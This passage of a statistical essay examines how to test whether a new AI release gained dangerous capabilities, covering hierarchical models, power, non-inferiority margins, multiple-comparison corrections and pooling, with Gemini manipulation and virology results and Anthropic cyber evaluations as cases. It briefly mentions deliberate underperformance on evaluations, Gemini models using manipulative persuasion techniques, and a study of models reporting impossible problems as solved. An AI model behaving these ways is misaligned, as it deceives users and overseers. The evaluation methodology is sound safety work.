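(τ² + average of ρ_i(1 − ρ_i)/N) / M

The first term in the brackets comes from what Wang calls data noise, and the second from prediction noise. Extra attempts reduce only the prediction noise. The same formula works for comparing two releases if τ² measures how much the improvement varies between problems and the second term includes both releases' attempts. When a new release improves by about the same amount on every problem, τ² is close to zero and pooling does little harm. In the invented example, nearly all the uncertainty about the wider class of problems comes from τ². Like Miller's analysis, the formula assumes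 that the problems are a random draw from that class.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* proposes a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws problems at random and then draws attempts within each problem. This is a sound way to account for both sources of chance when the problem set is large. With only 12 problems, its intervals are probably too narrow, as those of simpler bootstraps were in simulations.

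### A model with release and problem effects

A hierarchical model also separates the sources of chance, and unlike the sign-flip test it can handle unequal attempts and estimate the size of the improvement. It is called hierarchical because attempts belong to problems and problems belong to a wider class. For problem i and release j, a suitable version is:

successes_ij ~ Binomial(attempts_ij, p_ij)

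ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = a + b × new_j + u_i + v_i × new_j

u_i ~ Normal(0, s_u²) and v_i ~ Normal(0, s_v²)

In the first line, the number of successes depends on the number of attempts and a success rate p_ij. The second line models the logarithm of the odds of success, which can take any value, so the success rate stays between 0% and 100%. The variable new_j is 1 for the newer release and 0 for the earlier one. The number a sets the earlier release's success rate on a typical problem, and u_i makes problem i easier or harder than typical. The number b is the typical improvement between releases. If b were 1, a success rate would rise from 10% to 23%, or from 50% to 73%.

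The last term, v_i, lets the improvement differ from problem to problem. A simpler model without it would assume that the new release multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every problem. In the invented example, that model would count the 60 additional successes as 60 pieces of evidence for a general improvement, and it would be nearly as overconfident as the pooled test. With v_i included, the uncertainty about b depends mainly on the number of problems.

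UK AISI has published software for models of this kind. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, designed it partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Their most relevant example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with four models and 10 attempts per task at each setting. On most tasks a model either always succeeded or always failed, which an ordinary binomial model doesn't expect. They therefore added a layer of variation:

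θ ~ Beta(p × φ, (1 − p) × φ)

Here p is the success rate the model predicts from the AI system, difficulty level, reasoning effort and task. The actual rate, θ, varies around p, and it varies more when φ is smaller. If φ is small enough, most of the rates are close to 0% or 100%. This layer partly serves the same purpose as v_i, because it lets an AI system do unexpectedly well or badly on a particular task.

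Hierarchical models also share information between problems. A problem with 10 successes in 10 attempts gets an estimated rate somewhat below 100%, because the model also uses the release's results on the other problems. Luettgau and colleagues argue that "flat" models, which ignore this structure, overestimate effects and produce conclusions that are unlikely to hold for new data.

One piece of evidence they offer for this is weaker than it looks. Ordinary standard errors were much narrower than the 95% intervals from their model, but a range of one standard error either side of an estimate covers only about 68% of a bell curve. In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly. An ordinary 95% interval for that score runs from 44% to 50%, and theirs runs from 44% to 49%. The two methods give nearly the same interval when a model attempts each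 of many questions once.

The case is stronger for repeated attempts. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods on question sets and an agent benchmark. It reports that methods that ignored the data's hierarchical structure gave biased estimates, which could make two models look significantly different when they are not. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups of results.

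With only 12 problems, the data provide little information about s_v, so the interval for b also depends on the evaluator's prior for how much improvements vary. In the GAIA example, the prior for the spread of task effects was a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.5. If the spread were 0.5 and the success rate on a typical task were 50%, 95% of tasks would have predicted rates between 27% and 73%. That would be a strange assumption for hacking challenges that a release tends to solve every time or never, unless the additional layer made up for it. Luettgau and colleagues answer that using a prior at least makes the assumptions explicit, so others can criticise them. An evaluator can also report the result under several priors. If the conclusion changes, the 12 problems were not enough to support it.

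Luettgau and colleagues compare two AI systems by checking whether their intervals overlap. For two releases, the interval for b is more informative, because separate intervals can overlap even when the difference between the releases is clear, especially if both were tested on the same problems.

A hierarchical model can also improve decisions about alert thresholds, because it gives the probability that the true rate of correct answers exceeds the threshold. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a safety threshold at 25% correct, where few people would regard 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky. A developer could decide in advance to assess an AI system more closely whenever the probability of exceeding the threshold is above, say, 10%.

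### How often do individual problems change?

Two studies from 2026 ran each question repeatedly before and after a change of model. They reported very different counts of questions whose results had changed, partly because they used very different standards of evidence.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested two pairs of small public models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, with 10 attempts at each question. The total score rose by 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. To find changes on single questions, Cacioli used the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error could explain. The index is the change in a score divided by the standard error of the difference, and a value above 1.96 or below -1.96 counts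 as a reliable change.

The Qwen pair's total score rose by only 2.8 points, but 306 questions reliably improved and 254 reliably deteriorated. Half of these questions shifted by at least 9 successes in 10. If releases tested for dangerous capabilities behaved in the same way, evaluators should expect losses as well as gains, which would make a split such as 5–0 less common. But losses should be rarer when one release is much stronger than the other, and the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro was 42 points.

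Cacioli also checked how well a single answer per question would have detected the changes in the Llama pair, with the model always picking its most likely next word. Single answers missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, or 42%. They flagged 329 questions as changed, of which 83, or 25%, had not reliably changed. About 5% of all unchanged questions were flagged. The abstract gives this figure as 25%, which is the share of flagged questions that had not reliably changed.

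These figures depend on a lenient standard. Cacioli used one standard error for all the questions in a pair, although a question that a model gets right half the time varies far more than one it always fails. As a result, a change of 2 successes in 10 was enough to count as reliable, even though a question with an unchanged 50% success rate would show a change that large about half the time. The paper also reports 426 reliably changed questions for Llama in one place and 591 in another. It is plausible that single answers miss many real changes, but the 42% figure is rough.

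Yang and colleagues set a much stricter standard. They trained two small Qwen models to predict which questions they could solve, then tested whether this training had changed which ones the models could solve. With two versions of the training for each model, 490 mathematics questions and 722 programming problems, there were 4,848 comparisons. For each, they ran 32 attempts before the training and 32 after it, applied Fisher's exact test, and corrected for the number of tests. Only 32 comparisons remained significant, all of them in programming.

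Yang and colleagues also counted how many questions changed status when one success in five attempts was enough to count as solved, and used the pass@k formula to estimate how many would change for an unchanged model. A question with 4 successes in 32 attempts has a 51% chance of counting as solved in five, so two rounds of five attempts would disagree about it half the time. Averaged over all the questions, they expected an unchanged model to change status on 5.4%, and observed changes on 4.5%. On this evidence, the status changes were no more than noise, which could not have been determined from the solved and unsolved labels alone.

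Any developer that keeps a record of each attempt can run the same check on a set of hacking challenges to estimate how many status changes to expect from chance alone.

Yang and colleagues warn that the small number of surviving comparisons doesn't mean the other 4,816 stayed the same. To survive the correction, a comparison needed a p-value of about 0.0003 or lower. If a model had failed a question on all 32 attempts before the training, it would have needed at least 12 successes in 32 afterwards, so a rise from 0% to 30% on a single question would have gone undetected.

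## What does "no significant change" establish?

When a test finds no significant change, the two releases may be about equally capable, or the test may have had too little power to reveal a difference. Evaluators can calculate the power before they run anything. They can also use a test that requires positive evidence that any rise is small. (The powers, limits and sample sizes below are calculations made here, except where the text credits them to a source.)

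### The power of a test on 12 problems

Suppose the earlier release never solves any of 12 problems, and the newer one solves each with probability s. No losses are possible, so the exact McNemar test gives a p-value below 0.05 whenever there are at least six gains. The probability of exactly g gains is:

C(12, g) × s^g × (1 − s)^(12 − g)

The power is the sum of these probabilities from g = 6 to g = 12. For s = 30%, six gains have a probability of 7.9%, seven 2.9%, eight 0.8%, and nine or more 0.2%, which add up to 12%. A release that went from solving none of these problems to 30% of them would therefore show "no significant change" 88% of the time. For s = 50% the power is 61%, and for s = 70% it is 96%.

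With 40 problems, six gains are still enough, but a release with s = 30% now solves 12 on average. The chance that it solves fewer than six is below 1%, so the power is about 99%.

The same sum, run for different set sizes, gives the number of problems to prepare:

| Newer release's chance of solving each problem | Problems needed for 80% power | Problems needed for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 18 |
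| 30% | 25 | 33 |
| 20% | 39 | 50 |
| 10% | 78 | 103 |

To use such a table, evaluators first have to decide on the smallest rise that would matter for the safety decision. They have to base this on the potential harm, because the test results can't determine it. Next they choose a significance cut-off and the power they want. They should count only the problems that the earlier release failed, because the later release can't improve on problems the earlier one already solved.

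Power calculations also need to allow for losses. If each of 12 problems has a 40% chance of a gain and no chance of a loss, the power is 33%. If each problem also has a 10% chance of a loss, the power falls to 15%.

Miller gives a formula that also covers averaged scores. The number of questions needed is:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the squared bracket is 7.85. The variance ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question. The other two terms are the chance variation in each model's answers, divided by its number of attempts per question. In Miller's example, with variances he calls fictional but reasonable, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes about 969 questions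 even without variation between attempts. In another example, with 198 questions, increasing the attempts per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

The formula relies on a normal approximation and overstates power for small problem sets. If the earlier release solves nothing and the newer one solves 30%, the formula gives 19 problems for 80% power. With 19 problems, the exact McNemar test has only 53% power, and it needs 25 problems to reach 80%.

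### When no problem changes status

Even when both releases solve exactly the same problems in a set of 12, giving a p-value of 1, the result does not rule out a change across the wider class of problems. If a share c of that class would change status, a set of 12 would include none of those problems with probability (1 − c)^12. Setting this probability to 5%, as for any count of zero, gives a one-sided 95% upper limit on c of 22%.

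All of those changes could be gains, so even if the two releases match perfectly on 12 problems, the new one might solve an additional fifth of such problems. A p-value of 1 means the data contain no evidence of a change, but it does not usefully limit how large a change could be.

### Tests that require evidence of no important rise

Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an established one. A small trial that finds no significant difference would be a poor reason to switch. Instead, they decide in advance the largest loss of benefit they would accept, called the margin. Their null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse by at least that much, and if they can reject it, they call the new drug non-inferior. An equivalence test applies the margin in both directions, so researchers must reject both a rise and a fall of that size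 or larger.

The concern with dangerous capabilities is usually a rise, so the one-directional test fits better. Its null hypothesis is that the true score rose by at least the margin, and the data have to reject it. Like Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test for the absence of a capability, this reverses the burden of proof.

Suppose the margin is 20 percentage points. The rise equals the rate of gains minus the rate of losses, so it can't exceed the rate of gains. A simple, cautious test therefore checks whether the count of gains is low enough to reject a gain rate of 20% or more.

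On 12 problems, the best possible result is no gains. If the true gain rate were 20%, that would happen with probability 0.8^12, or 6.9%. This is above 5%, so a set of 12 problems can never pass this test.

Now suppose the evaluators use 40 problems and find three gains and one loss, so the score rises by 5 points. If the gain rate were 20%, three or fewer gains would occur only 2.8% of the time, so they can reject a rise of 20 points. The one-sided upper limit on the gain rate is 18%.

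Equally capable releases can still fail this test by chance. A fourth gain would have raised the p-value to 7.6%, too high to pass. If the releases are equally capable but each problem has a 5% chance of becoming a gain through luck in the attempts, the set of 40 passes 86% of the time. If that chance is 10%, it passes only 42% of the time. The test is also stricter than necessary because it ignores losses. Evaluators can instead check whether the upper limit of Tango's interval, which accounts for losses, is below the margin.

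The choice of margin can decide the result. With a 25-point margin, a set of 12 with no gains would pass, because 0.75^12 is 3.2%. A developer who picks the margin after seeing the scores can almost always find one that the new release passes, so a pass means little unless the developer recorded the margin and the reason for it beforehand.

### Gemini 3 Pro's biology scores

In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google found statistically significant improvements on LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology research questions, with a notable gain over Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the previous best model, on questions about DNA cloning. It found "no statistically significant changes" on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers troubleshooting of complex laboratory work with viruses. Google treats low scores on such multiple-choice tests as an indirect sign that a model is less likely to be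 able to help someone cause harm, and says the knowledge they test is necessary but not sufficient for giving such help.

The two results don't establish that Gemini 3 Pro improved at general biology but not at virology, because tests with different precision can give opposite results for the same change. If both scores rose by 6 points, with a standard error of 2.5 points on one benchmark and 3.5 on the other, the p-values would be 0.016 and 0.086. To show that the improvements differed, Google would have to test the difference between them.

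The size of the rise that the virology test could have missed depends partly on which version Google used. SecureBio, the organisation that developed VCT, describes it as having 322 questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of 279 and leaves out the 172 that need images, so 107 remain. With the variances from Miller's second example, the smallest rise that a test on 322 questions would detect 80% of the time is about 10 points with one attempt per question, and about 5 points with unlimited attempts. On 107 questions, the figures are 18 and 9 points. Two Gemini releases may do badly on the same questions more often than Miller's example assumes, which would make smaller changes detectable.

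These figures concern virology troubleshooting in general. Google's report says that Google asked each question a varying number of times, shuffled the answer choices, and reported the overall share of correct responses. It doesn't say how Google tested for significance. If the test accounted only for variation between attempts, "no significant change" could be quite a precise finding about these questions but a much less precise one about virology troubleshooting in general.

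SecureBio reports a score of 52.0% ± 0.3% for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, based on at least ten runs. If a model answers consistently and gets about half of 322 independent questions right, the choice of questions alone produces a standard error of nearly 2.8 points. The ± 0.3% can therefore reflect only how much the score would vary if SecureBio asked the same questions again.

SecureBio also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next release, was the first frontier model it had tested to outscore every human expert who took VCT. The improvement may have come with that release, so this doesn't show that Google missed a rise in Gemini 3 Pro. But anyone who took "no significant change" to mean that Gemini's virology skills had levelled off would have been wrong within three months.

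### Could the manipulation study have found a difference?

Google tested manipulation in a study with 610 participants. One group talked to a chatbot that was told to persuade them of a position and could use manipulative techniques. A control group read flashcards with arguments. Google measured whether people changed their beliefs and whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both had significantly more effect than the flashcards on most measures, but Google found no significant difference between the two models.

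Google reports group sizes of 421 for the chatbot and 189 for the flashcards "for each model". These add up to 610, the study's total, so the 421 may have been split between the two models, with about 210 people each. The calculations below cover both readings.

They also need typical response rates. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail and applies it to Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. On public policy questions, about 40% of those who talked to a model instructed to manipulate them were willing to sign a petition, and 15% were willing to donate. About 49% of those who began with the opposite view switched sides, but only about 45% of participants began with that view, so the group for that measure is less than half the size.

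If Gemini 2.5 Pro had those rates, these are the smallest rises that the study would have detected 80% of the time:

| Measure | Assumed rate for the earlier release | With about 210 people per model | With 421 people per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a petition | 40% | 14 points | 10 points |
| Donates | 15% | 11 points | 7 points |
| Switches sides | 49% | 20 points | 14 points |

These are large effects for a conversation with a chatbot. In the larger study, 34% of people who only read flashcards were willing to sign, so the model's advantage over the cards was about 7 points. If Gemini 3 Pro had gained another 7 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro, doubling that advantage, the smaller study would have had only a 28% chance of a significant result with 210 people per model, or 50% with 421.

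To show that petition signing had risen by less than 5 points, Google would have needed about 1,190 people per model, assuming no true difference, 80% power and a one-sided test at the 5% level. That is close to the number in each condition of the larger study's public policy experiments, so a study that size was feasible.

The one change Google found was that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with or without instructions to persuade. Google saw no evidence that this made it more effective, and other research also suggests that using the techniques more may not mean greater success. Akbulut and colleagues found them in 30.3% of responses when the model was instructed to use them and 8.8% when it was given only a goal, yet for most outcomes the two conditions did not differ significantly. Some techniques, such as appeals to fear, were associated with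 less change of belief. They also found that the model's effect varied widely by subject and was strongest for financial decisions. Google compared the two releases using petitions and donations, so its results provide little evidence about whether the newer one is better at influencing investments.

The next comparison was even less informative. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes of belief relative to the flashcards, "the same as Gemini 3 Pro", and gives no interval. With groups like those above, a 95% interval around an odds ratio of 3.6 would have a lower limit of about 2 and an upper limit between 6 and 7. Two releases with identical estimates could therefore differ considerably.

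### What counts as a material increase?

These comparisons matter because a "material increase in performance" is one trigger for Google to reassess a later version. Statistical significance doesn't determine whether an increase is material. A rise from 6 to 11 solved hacking challenges is surely material, although it wasn't significant. A gain of half a point on a benchmark with tens of thousands of questions could be significant but too small to matter.

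Google does not define a material increase as a number. According to its 2026 framework, Google considers a new version's origin, size, types of input and scores on general benchmarks, and may also run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests. General benchmarks are large, so they can reveal or rule out fairly small changes. However, a model might improve at hacking or virology without improving much in general.

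The burden of proof is the weaker part of Google's procedure. Google ran its full set of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, then ran limited additional tests on the final version. It reports that the limited tests did not provide "sufficient evidence to conclude" that a full re-evaluation was necessary. Under that rule, tests that are less able to detect a change make a re-evaluation less likely. A non-inferiority rule would reverse this, because Google could skip the re-evaluation only if the limited tests ruled out a score increase of a stated size.

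The objection is that small sets of hard problems would almost never rule out a material rise, so every minor update would need a full assessment. Google DeepMind's approach partly answers this. The company says it tests models at fixed intervals as well as when it detects a "significant capability jump", and a scheduled assessment doesn't depend on any test's statistical power. It also measures change from the last full assessment, so it can't miss a series of small rises just because each one is immaterial.

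People can still dispute individual releases. When Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 without publishing safety results, Nathan Calvin, a critic, pointed to its "dramatic jump in capabilities". Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Google maintained the increase did not trigger its framework's requirements, though it had done additional safety testing. With a published margin, outsiders could have checked the scores against it.

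### The costs of the two mistakes

The 5% significance level is a convention, and nothing about dangerous capabilities makes it the right one. There is a good case for a looser level when deciding whether to look more closely at a model, because missing a rise in capability is worse than doing an unnecessary assessment.

The table shows what evaluators gain by loosening the cut-off on a 12-problem test. The third column gives results if the earlier release solves no problems and the newer one has a 30% chance of solving each. The last column gives results if the releases are equally capable and each problem has a 30% chance of being solved by only one of them.

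| Cut-off | Gains needed if there are no losses | Chance of detecting the rise | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, two-sided | 6 | 12% | 0.3% |
| 5%, one-sided | 5 | 28% | 0.7% |
| 10%, one-sided | 4 | 51% | 2.3% |
| 20%, one-sided | 3 | 75% | 8.6% |

Because the exact test is conservative, even the 20% cut-off gives a false alarm in fewer than one comparison in ten. Moving from the strictest rule to the loosest raises the false-alarm rate by 8 percentage points and lowers the rate of missed rises by 63 points. If one release in ten has a rise of this size, the looser rule is better whenever a missed rise is at least 1.2 times as bad as an unnecessary assessment. If only one in a hundred does, a missed rise has to be at least 13 times as bad. For a capability that could contribute to mass casualties, either condition seems easy to meet.

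False alarms, however, take up experts' time, may delay a release, and may lead to additional safeguards that can block legitimate work by biologists and security researchers. Staff who have seen many false alarms may also take the next alarm less seriously. A one-sided test also ignores falls in the score, which can be a sign of a broken tool or a model that is deliberately underperforming. Google checks for deliberate underperformance separately.

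Google has already accepted at least one alarm of this kind. At first it could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, but later analysis found that the model had not. When a model is near a critical level, the safeguards that Google's rules require in such cases seem worth applying even if the alarm turns out to be false.

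The case for looser cut-offs applies to deciding whether to investigate, not to making public claims. Three gains and no losses can justify another week of testing, but the two-sided p-value is 0.25. A developer who used that evidence to announce that a model had become more dangerous would often be wrong.

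## What happens when many releases and evaluations are compared?

A developer that tests a new release on hacking, biology, chemistry and manipulation, and compares it with two earlier releases, can easily run 20 statistical tests. The more tests it runs, the more likely it is that luck alone makes one of them look like a real change. At the same time, each set of problems may be too small to reveal a change that did happen. Corrections for multiple tests address the first difficulty, and pooling results across sets addresses the second. (The p-values, error rates and averages below are calculations made here, except where the text credits them to a source.)

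### How false alarms add up

If nothing has changed and a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Exact tests on small question sets produce fewer false alarms. When two releases are equally capable and each of 12 problems has a 30% chance of switching between solved and unsolved, the exact McNemar test has a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, so 20 such tests have about a 6% chance of producing at least one false alarm. In Arawjo's simulations, the same test had a false-alarm rate of 0.3% with 20 questions and only 1.8% with 100.

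Correcting these tests for multiple comparisons makes them even more conservative. Arawjo simulated comparisons among 3 to 20 models at once, using the less conservative mid-p version of McNemar's test. With 15 questions and a standard correction, only 0.2% of simulations produced at least one false alarm, although the correction allowed 5%.

### Three standard corrections

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which is the same as dividing the 5% cut-off by that number. With 20 tests, the cut-off is 0.25%. The smallest split without losses that passes is 10–0, with a p-value of 0.0020, compared with 0.0039 for 9–0. With one loss, a release needs 13 gains to pass. On a set of 12 problems, a 10–0 split is possible only if the earlier release solved two or fewer.

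Holm's correction, from 1979, is never stricter than Bonferroni's. It puts the p-values in order and multiplies the lowest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first adjusted value above 5%. Both corrections keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests are related, as they are when several use the same earlier release.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, from 1995, is instead designed to keep the share of announced changes that are false to no more than 5% on average. With m tests, the developer ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/m. The developer then announces that change and all those with smaller p-values. The 5% limit holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependent ones.

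A recent study of engineering problems shows how much the choice matters. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on mechanics problems in late September and early October 2026. It did not study dangerous capabilities, but it compared successive releases with exact McNemar tests on small problem sets. The table shows six comparisons on 25 problems, with the paper's own Holm figures.

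| Newer or stronger model against the other | Split | Uncorrected p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, Sonnet 5 | 11–0 | 0.001 | 0.0059 | 0.0059 | 0.0059 |
| Opus 5, Opus 4.8 | 6–0 | 0.031 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.094 |
| GPT-6-Astra, GPT-6-Sol | 2–0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Opus 5.5, Opus 5 | 0–2 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra | 0–2 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
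| GPT-6-Sol, GPT-5.6-Sol | 3–2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 6–0 split would have been significant if Yang and Wang had run no other test. They treated these six comparisons as exploratory, partly because they had picked problem types that Sonnet 5 failed. This selection favours Sonnet 5.5 in the first row.

Researchers have to judge which tests to count together. Fourteen models can form 91 pairs, and correcting for all of them would require a 12–0 split for a significant result. Yang and Wang avoided this by naming six comparisons for the main analysis.

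For fewer than 30 problems, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, a refinement of Holm's for comparing every pair in a group. If release A differs from release B, then release C can't be equal to both, so fewer of the remaining comparisons can be false alarms. The gain was small across the pass-or-fail simulations, where the best model came out significantly ahead of all the others 22.8% of the time with Shaffer's procedure, 21.9% with Holm's and 21.0% with Bonferroni's.

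Under a strict correction, adding a chemistry test makes a developer's hacking test less likely to detect a rise. The correction suits public claims but, like the 5% cut-off, is too strict for deciding where to look more closely. If the developer investigated every split of 3–0 or stronger across 20 sets of 12 problems, it could expect one or two false alarms per release under the assumptions above.

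### Tests that could never have succeeded

A comparison with five or fewer status changes cannot have a p-value below 0.05, so it can't produce a false alarm and we don't need to correct for it. Tarone's 1990 correction uses this fact.

For each comparison, evaluators calculate the lowest p-value possible given its number of status changes. Then they try k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each time counting the comparisons whose lowest possible p-value is no more than 0.05/k. They stop at the first k that is at least as large as the count and use 0.05/k as the cut-off.

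Suppose that 16 of 20 comparisons have five or fewer status changes and the other four have eight. The lowest possible p-value with eight changes is 0.0078, so the count is 4 for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the procedure stops at k = 4. The cut-off is therefore 0.0125 instead of Bonferroni's 0.0025, so an 8–0 split passes. The evaluators can set the cut-off without knowing which changes were gains, so it doesn't depend on whether the results favour the newer release.

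Yang and Wang also ran a test of this kind. Their main set of problems came from five families, and in two comparisons the newer model did better in all five. As they point out, a two-sided test that treats each family as one observation can't give a p-value below 0.0625 with only five families, so even these results could not reach significance.

Tarone's correction would have changed one of Yang and Wang's conclusions. When they retested four Anthropic models, one analysis gave Sonnet 5.5 a 6–0 lead over Sonnet 5 on seven problems. Holm's correction for four tests raised the p-value from 0.031 to 0.125. Tarone's method would have left out the other three comparisons, which had only two, three and no status changes, and the 6–0 split would have remained significant at 0.031. The 6–0 split in the table would still not have been significant, because the cut-off there would have been 0.025.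 Yang and Wang had chosen Holm's correction beforehand, so switching after seeing the result would have been another way of picking the most favourable test.

### A corrected result that did not hold

A result that survives a correction may still not hold up. The main part of Yang and Wang's study used 30 pairs of problems, each with one valid problem and one made impossible by a flaw, such as a load greater than the structure could carry. A model passed the flawed version if it reported that it couldn't solve the problem or withheld an answer.

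On the 21 pairs used for the main tests, Opus 5 led Opus 4.8 by 15–1 (p = 0.0026 after Holm's correction). About a day later, Yang and Wang repeated the test with the same prompts, and Opus 5 led by 2–0. In the retest, Opus 5 rejected 12 of the 30 flawed problems, down from 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs. Its results on the valid problems barely changed, and it led Opus 4.8 on them by 6–2 in the retest (uncorrected p = 0.29).

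Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model behind its service or the model varied more than three runs had shown. Either way, something seems to have shifted many of Opus 5's answers together, while the McNemar test assumes that status changes are independent. Correcting for the number of tests does not protect against such a shift, but repeating the evaluation on another day can reveal it.

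### Pooling the status changes

When several small evaluation sets each give a weak result, evaluators can add up the gains and losses across the sets and run one exact McNemar test on the totals. This works because, if capability hasn't changed between releases, each item whose result changes is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, whichever set it comes from.

Suppose a developer has three sets of hacking challenges, with these results:

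| Set | Split | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3–0 | 0.25 |
| B | 2–0 | 0.50 |
| C | 4–1 | 0.375 |
| All three | 9–1 | 0.021 |

None of the sets is convincing alone, but together they are fairly strong evidence of a rise.

The pooled p-value is valid only if the developer chose the sets before seeing the results. For example, two equally capable releases might be compared on ten sets, with three status changes in each. If the developer pooled the three sets with the most gains, it would find at least eight gains among the nine changes 36% of the time. If it had chosen three sets in advance, it would find this 2% of the time.

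The sets should also measure the same capability. If a release gained six correct answers in biology and lost six in chemistry, the pooled split would be 6–6, with a p-value of 1, and pooling would hide two large changes.

Finally, each problem should count only once when results are combined. In Yang and Wang's results on valid problems, Opus 5 led Opus 4.8 by 6–0 on the set of 25 and by 5–1 on the valid halves of the 30 pairs, which are different problems of the same types. Together these make 11–1, with a p-value of 0.006. Adding the 6–2 from the retest would lower the p-value to 0.003, but the retest reused the same 30 problems, so it mostly measures how consistent the models are.

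Even 0.006 is somewhat too low. Yang and Wang did not plan to pool these sets, and three of the six gains on the first set came from one family of problems about a beam on a bed that can push but not pull.

### Five small cyber categories

Developers often divide their cyber results into categories that are too small to test separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has separate results for web, crypto (breaking encryption), pwn (exploiting flaws in running programs), rev (reverse engineering) and network challenges.

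If a developer publishes only the number solved in each category, readers can still work out a range of p-values. Suppose the earlier release solved a of n problems and the newer one solved b, which is at least as many. The number of losses must be between zero and the smaller of a and n − b, and the gains exceed the losses by b − a. The counts in this table are invented and are not Anthropic's:

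| Category | Problems | Earlier release | Newer release | Possible splits | Possible p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 12 | 9 | 11 | 2–0 to 3–1 | 0.50 to 0.63 |
| Crypto | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2–0 to 6–4 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| Pwn | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2–0 to 5–3 | 0.50 to 0.73 |
| Rev | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2–0 to 4–2 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| Network | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1–0 to 2–1 | 1 |
| All five | 44 | 23 | 32 | 9–0 to 20–11 | 0.004 to 0.15 |

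No category could be significant alone, however its gains and losses were split. The pooled result is significant only if the newer release lost four problems or fewer. A developer could show whether it is significant by publishing the number of losses in each category, which would reveal nothing about the problems themselves.

A summary can easily leave out losses, meaning challenges that an earlier model solved and the new one did not. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), a short notice about tests carried out with the security company Pattern Labs, describes Opus 4 as "consistently succeeding where previous models failed", which covers only gains. A test of whether Opus 4 was better overall would also need its losses against a particular earlier model.

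A significant pooled result would show improvement on this mixture of challenges, but not which skill improved. For a threat that depends mainly on exploiting flaws in programs, the relevant evidence is the pwn results, which are inconclusive in this example.

### Several checkpoints, one reported score

Developers often test a model several times during training. Anthropic evaluated multiple snapshots of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, some with safety training and some without. It usually repeated every evaluation on each snapshot, both with and without extended thinking where possible. Extended thinking is a mode in which the model reasons for longer. Different snapshots did best in different areas. For its safety decision, Anthropic compiled the scores from all snapshots, an approach it called conservative. The system card reports the final model's results unless otherwise noted.

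The two uses need different scores. Suppose five snapshots are equally capable, and each has an even chance of solving each of 12 problems. On average, a single snapshot solves 6, the best of the five solves about 8, and the worst solves about 4. If the alert threshold were 9, any given snapshot would reach it 7% of the time, but at least one of the five would reach it 32% of the time.

Using the highest score among a release's snapshots to trigger an alert is cautious, because it makes the developer less likely to miss a dangerous model. But using it to measure change is misleading unless the developer treats both releases the same way, because the best of five new snapshots would tend to outscore a predecessor tested once, even with no improvement. Reporting only the lowest score would be worse, since it could hide a real rise. Comparing the two final models avoids both errors, provided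 the developer didn't use these scores to choose which snapshot to release.

### Looking again and again

Checking the results repeatedly causes similar errors. Suppose evaluators keep adding problems, run the exact McNemar test after every status change and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. If the releases are equally capable, they will declare a difference within the first 20 status changes about 11% of the time. If they ran a single test after 20 changes, they would do so 4% of the time. Evaluators who want to stop early need a test designed for repeated checks, like the sequential tests of absence described earlier.

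A developer that tests each new release against its predecessor also runs repeated tests. Over ten releases, tests with a true 5% false-alarm rate would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Bonferroni's correction would require a 9–0 split each time, which few releases could achieve on 12 problems. If the developer instead compares every release with the same early model, and that model scored low by chance, all its successors will look better than they are. Rerunning the early model from time to time reduces this risk.

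### Testing for a trend

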